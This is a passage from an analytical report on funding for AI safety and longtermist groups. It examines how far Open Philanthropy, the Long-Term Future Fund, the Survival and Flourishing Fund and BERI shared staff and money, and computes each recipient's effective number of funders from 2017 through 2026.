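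Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds on strategy. So by 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff had influence over LTFF at two levels. There is no evidence that they used it to block or require particular grants. EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did, although some of its employees saw a great deal.

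Between Beckstead's departure and April 2021, none of LTFF's named managers appears to have worked for Open Philanthropy. In those two and a half years, LTFF approved roughly half of the $9.0 million it gave before 2022. The case for independent judgement is strongest for those grants.

### Evaluators shared with SFF

LTFF's independence from SFF is more doubtful. Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu were both LTFF managers in late 2019, when SFF named them among its recommenders. They were two of that round's six evaluators.

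The two funders supported some of the same new projects that quarter. In November 2019, LTFF gave $50,000 to the Topos Institute, $25,000 to Jason Crawford for his work on the history of progress, and $62,000 to a British parliamentary group for future generations. In SFF's round, Tallinn gave the same three recipients $150,000, $20,000 and $80,000. They received 29 per cent of the money in LTFF's round and 12 per cent of the money in SFF's.

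Habryka and Zhu could have brought the same opinion to both funders' discussions of the Topos Institute. They could also have learned about the projects through one funder and helped the other avoid paying for the same thing. In either case, the institute's second grant is weaker evidence of its quality than independent approval by a second set of experts would be.

Zhu left LTFF in early 2020, but Habryka stayed and continued to evaluate applications for SFF. When LTFF applied to SFF in 2021, Habryka, who also ran LessWrong, was both an LTFF manager and an SFF recommender. SFF did not publish who scored that application, and he may have recused himself.

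### Money that passed between funders

Open Philanthropy helped to fund BERI itself. Its July 2017 grant was partly for BERI's core staff, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). Two months later, BERI announced its grants programme. Counting later grants for BERI's work with CHAI and for new collaborations, Open Philanthropy gave BERI at least $1.26 million.

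None of these grants was meant for BERI to give away, so they do not make Open Philanthropy a source of BERI's donations. They may have made it easier for BERI to run a grants programme by paying for part of its office. Tallinn could have covered those costs from his $5 million, but BERI would then have had slightly less to give its grantees.

Tallinn made a larger transfer to LTFF, giving it $675,000 and $1,417,000 through SFF in 2021. Together, these grants equalled about 44 per cent of the $4.7 million in LTFF's three reports for that year. That percentage overstates his share of the year's spending because the second grant came late in the year. The first grant alone equalled 14 per cent.

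LTFF had therefore begun to depend on Tallinn by the end of the period, although its managers still decided who got his money. It has no known grant from Open Philanthropy before February 2022. EA Funds said in 2023 that most of LTFF's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, even though Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of its budget the previous year.

### How many funders did each recipient have?

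Counting funders exaggerates diversity if one of them gives nearly everything. The effective number of funders corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p₁ is the first funder's share of the money, p₂ the second's, and so on. If two funders each give half, N is 2. If one gives 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, N is only 1.2.

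Of the recorded grants for MIRI's own work from 2017 to 2021, Open Philanthropy gave 84.3 per cent, BERI 6.5, SFF 5.2 and LTFF 4.0. This gives

N = 1 / (0.843² + 0.065² + 0.052² + 0.040²) ≈ 1.39.

Treating BERI and SFF as one funder, since Tallinn provided most of the money for both, changes the results as follows.

| Recipient | BERI and SFF separate | BERI and SFF merged |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.39 | 1.38 |
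| CFAR with LessWrong | 2.27 | 1.62 |
| CFAR alone | 3.24 | 2.11 |
| LessWrong alone | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Counting BERI and SFF as one funder makes almost no difference for MIRI, because Open Philanthropy's share was so large. For CFAR and LessWrong combined, it removes more than half of the apparent diversity beyond a single funder. BERI and SFF together gave those two groups 76 per cent of the recorded money, Open Philanthropy 20 per cent and LTFF 5 per cent.

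The merger is slightly too broad, because some of SFF's money did not come from Tallinn. Counting the Casey and Family Foundation's $500,000 for Lightcone as a separate source would raise LessWrong's figure from 1.00 to 1.43, and the combined figure for CFAR and LessWrong from 1.62 to 1.93.

The table covers only the four funders, and including other donors would raise all the numbers. Open Philanthropy expected to provide about 60 per cent of MIRI's budget in 2020 and 2021. If thousands of small donors had given the other 40 per cent, MIRI would have had an effective number of about 2.8 in those years. With fewer, larger donors, the number would have been lower.

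One could also count decision-makers instead of sources of money. Beckstead made the decisions on $489,000 of LTFF's grants to MIRI. Moving that sum to Open Philanthropy's side lowers MIRI's figure to 1.29.

Each recipient had a low effective number of funders, but they did not all rely on the same one. MIRI depended mostly on Open Philanthropy and LessWrong on Tallinn, so a group that one funder disliked might still have found support from the other. But funding across the field was very uneven. If the smaller funders count as one, the field's effective number of funders in 2019 was about 1.1.

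### Did the smaller funders' grants add to the total?

The smaller funders' money had less effect where it led Open Philanthropy to reduce its own grants. But outside donations could also increase those grants, as under Open Philanthropy's rule for 80,000 Hours.

If Open Philanthropy will pay for at most a share s of a group's budget, and the group could use more money, each extra dollar from another donor allows Open Philanthropy to give s/(1 − s) dollars more. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. If it treated that as a ceiling, an extra dollar from BERI would have let Open Philanthropy give another dollar. With a ceiling of 60 per cent, it could have given another $1.50.

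If Open Philanthropy instead filled whatever gap remained in MIRI's budget, each dollar from BERI would have replaced one from Open Philanthropy. Either could have been true in different years. MIRI's budget was growing, which makes full replacement less likely, but Open Philanthropy did not say what it would have given if the smaller funders had given nothing.

The Long-Term Future Fund argued that its "fair share" rule for established organisations helped donors coordinate and encouraged grantees to find several sources of income, so that losing one would do less damage. The rule also made LTFF less of an alternative to Open Philanthropy. If every small donor pays only a share in proportion to its size, an organisation that loses its largest funder must still find most of its budget elsewhere.

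Some of LTFF's own grants were meant to provide only temporary support. In July 2021 it paid Thomas Moynihan $27,819 to write a book on the history of longtermist thinking while he waited for another funder's grant to arrive. The year before, it had given Charlie Rogers-Smith $7,900 as "bridge funding" until an Oxford professor could decide whether to support his research. These grants prevented a gap in income, but someone else may have paid for most of the work. JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers to AI safety, expected that without LTFF's $25,000 he would have to take an ordinary job. If he was right, that grant had a much larger effect.

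Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also consulted for Open Philanthropy, argued in 2016 that small donors should not worry too much about displacing Open Philanthropy's money. If a small donor's gift leads Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less to the same group, it can spend that dollar on the next-best option it knows of. The small donor's dollar then does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar.

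Shulman thought that small donors willing to take risks should aim to do better than this by using a donor lottery. For example, 100 people might each put in $1,000 and draw one winner, who decides where all $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $1,000 on average, but the winner has good reason to spend weeks researching where to give, which would not be worthwhile for a $1,000 gift. A very large donor, by contrast, gives away so much that its last dollar may go to something much less promising than its first.

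The argument for a lottery applies in part to Tallinn, though he was far too rich to need one. He had enough money to justify paying for careful evaluation, but not too much to concentrate on a few dozen groups a year. Shulman's reassurance works only for donors who trust how Open Philanthropy spends its last dollar. If people give to SFF or LTFF because they disagree with Open Philanthropy, their money would in effect go to the priorities they wanted to avoid.

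The smaller funders' grants were least likely to displace Open Philanthropy's money when the recipient had no Open Philanthropy grant that could be reduced. This was true of most of the people LTFF funded and, as far as is known, of 38 recipients in SFF's rounds. These grants are the most likely to have added to total funding, although another donor might have made them instead.

### Criticism of concentrated funding

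In a paper published in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge argued that research on existential risk relied on a narrow set of values and assumptions that most people did not share. When Cremer publicised the paper, she wrote that some senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised leading figures could lose funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. She called for breaking up the large funding bodies, giving more people a say in their spending and making groups less reliant on technology billionaires.

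A fear of losing money does not show that funders punish critics, and Cremer herself worked at the Future of Humanity Institute while it was receiving millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. But people can keep quiet without any punishment. When EA Funds explained in 2023 why it wanted more distance from Open Philanthropy, it listed making people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy as one of the benefits, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

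It also described several conversations in which fund managers had argued for giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight in grant decisions than either the head of EA Funds or the Open Philanthropy employee evaluating EA Funds thought necessary. These remarks show that a funder can lose some independence without being told to defer. However, they concern the years when Open Philanthropy was paying a large part of the funds' costs, so they may not describe LTFF before 2022.

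Breaking up a large funder would not necessarily create independent ones. Open Philanthropy could have split into five organisations that all answered to Moskovitz and Tuna, much as BERI and SFF both relied on Tallinn. Giving many people a say might also have made grants more conventional, since meditation research and cryonics would probably not have won a popular vote.

The smaller funders answered only part of the criticism. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could try Tallinn's recommenders or LTFF's managers, but researchers who rejected the field's shared assumptions had less to gain. Tallinn was another technology investor worried about AI, and his recommenders came largely from the same circle of organisations.

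### LTFF separates from Open Philanthropy, 2023

Open Philanthropy's later pullback gives some idea of how independent the other money was. In the summer of 2023, LTFF and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. Bergal planned to step down as chair that October, and Zabel would stop advising the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match, giving LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

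The match was meant to let people outside Open Philanthropy decide whether LTFF deserved money. It therefore excluded donors who gave more than $20 million a year to the wider field, which probably ruled out Tallinn.

EA Funds believed that LTFF could spend $1 million a month on good projects. It expected ordinary donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving LTFF $640,000 a month short. Donors would have to give $1.75 million to use up the whole match, more than twice what EA Funds expected from them over six months. LTFF had raised enough to use it all by 21 December 2023, according to an update on the EA Funds announcement.

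LTFF therefore had supporters other than Open Philanthropy and Tallinn who would give more when asked. However, they had a strong incentive to give, since each dollar they donated brought LTFF three dollars in total. Open Philanthropy still supplied two-thirds of the resulting $5.25 million.

The separation from Open Philanthropy was also incomplete. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) describes $602,000 from Open Philanthropy, mainly to pay staff who handled operations and grant logistics. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, which announced the funds' return to CEA, said Open Philanthropy was expected to keep supporting these costs through its funding of CEA.

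### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas, 2024

Good Ventures' decision in 2024 was a harder test because it came without a match. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) reported that the foundation would leave a handful of areas, including support for the rationality community, that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. If Tallinn was a reserve funder for groups that Open Philanthropy dropped, SFF's rounds should have grown soon afterwards.

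| Year | Total of SFF's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |
| 2026 (main round) | $63.6m |

The totals up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. At Tallinn's request, SFF's 2023 figure includes $9.6 million distributed by another programme, Lightspeed Grants.

SFF's rounds shrank in 2024, even excluding the Lightspeed money, and grew again in 2025. The fall suggests that Tallinn's giving mostly followed his own wealth and priorities, as one would expect from an independent donor. If so, a group that lost Open Philanthropy's support could not count on him to replace it. The fall does not show that he refused to help, because SFF may already have settled much of the 2024 round when Good Ventures announced its withdrawal that June.

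By 2025 Tallinn was SFF's only funder, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which suggested groups that other donors could support in addition to his giving. SFF also began to make some of his money conditional on grantees raising money elsewhere. SFF's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says that these matching pledges were partly meant to diversify the field's funding and make grantees more independent, so SFF evidently also saw reliance on Tallinn as a problem.

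### Moskovitz joins SFF's round, 2026

The next large donor was Moskovitz. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed him beside Tallinn as a source for 70 of the 115 grants in its main round. If the amounts are listed in the same order as the names, he gave about $29.0 million. Tallinn gave $25.1 million and promised up to $9.0 million more in matching pledges. By the measure used above, SFF's main round had one effective funder in 2025 and about two in 2026.

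Some of Moskovitz's money went to work that Open Philanthropy had doubted or stopped funding. He funded Lightcone again and gave $166,000 to a network for agent foundations researchers, to which Tallinn gave $37,000. Moskovitz seems to have found something in SFF's evaluations that he was not getting from his own foundation's grantmaking. This supports the view that SFF's judgement differed from Open Philanthropy's, though SFF's recommenders in 2026 were not those of 2019.

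It also makes SFF less of a separate source of money. A group that Open Philanthropy turns down can now apply to SFF and still receive Moskovitz's money. This makes his giving more varied, but the group still depends on his fortune.

Lightcone Commons, a new funder that Habryka announced in 2026, combines the old sources even more closely. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the new funder's first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others, and that it uses the S-Process to choose grants. The bulletin estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, SFF $35 million and LTFF $3 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other large donors, directed another $60 million, more than SFF and LTFF combined.
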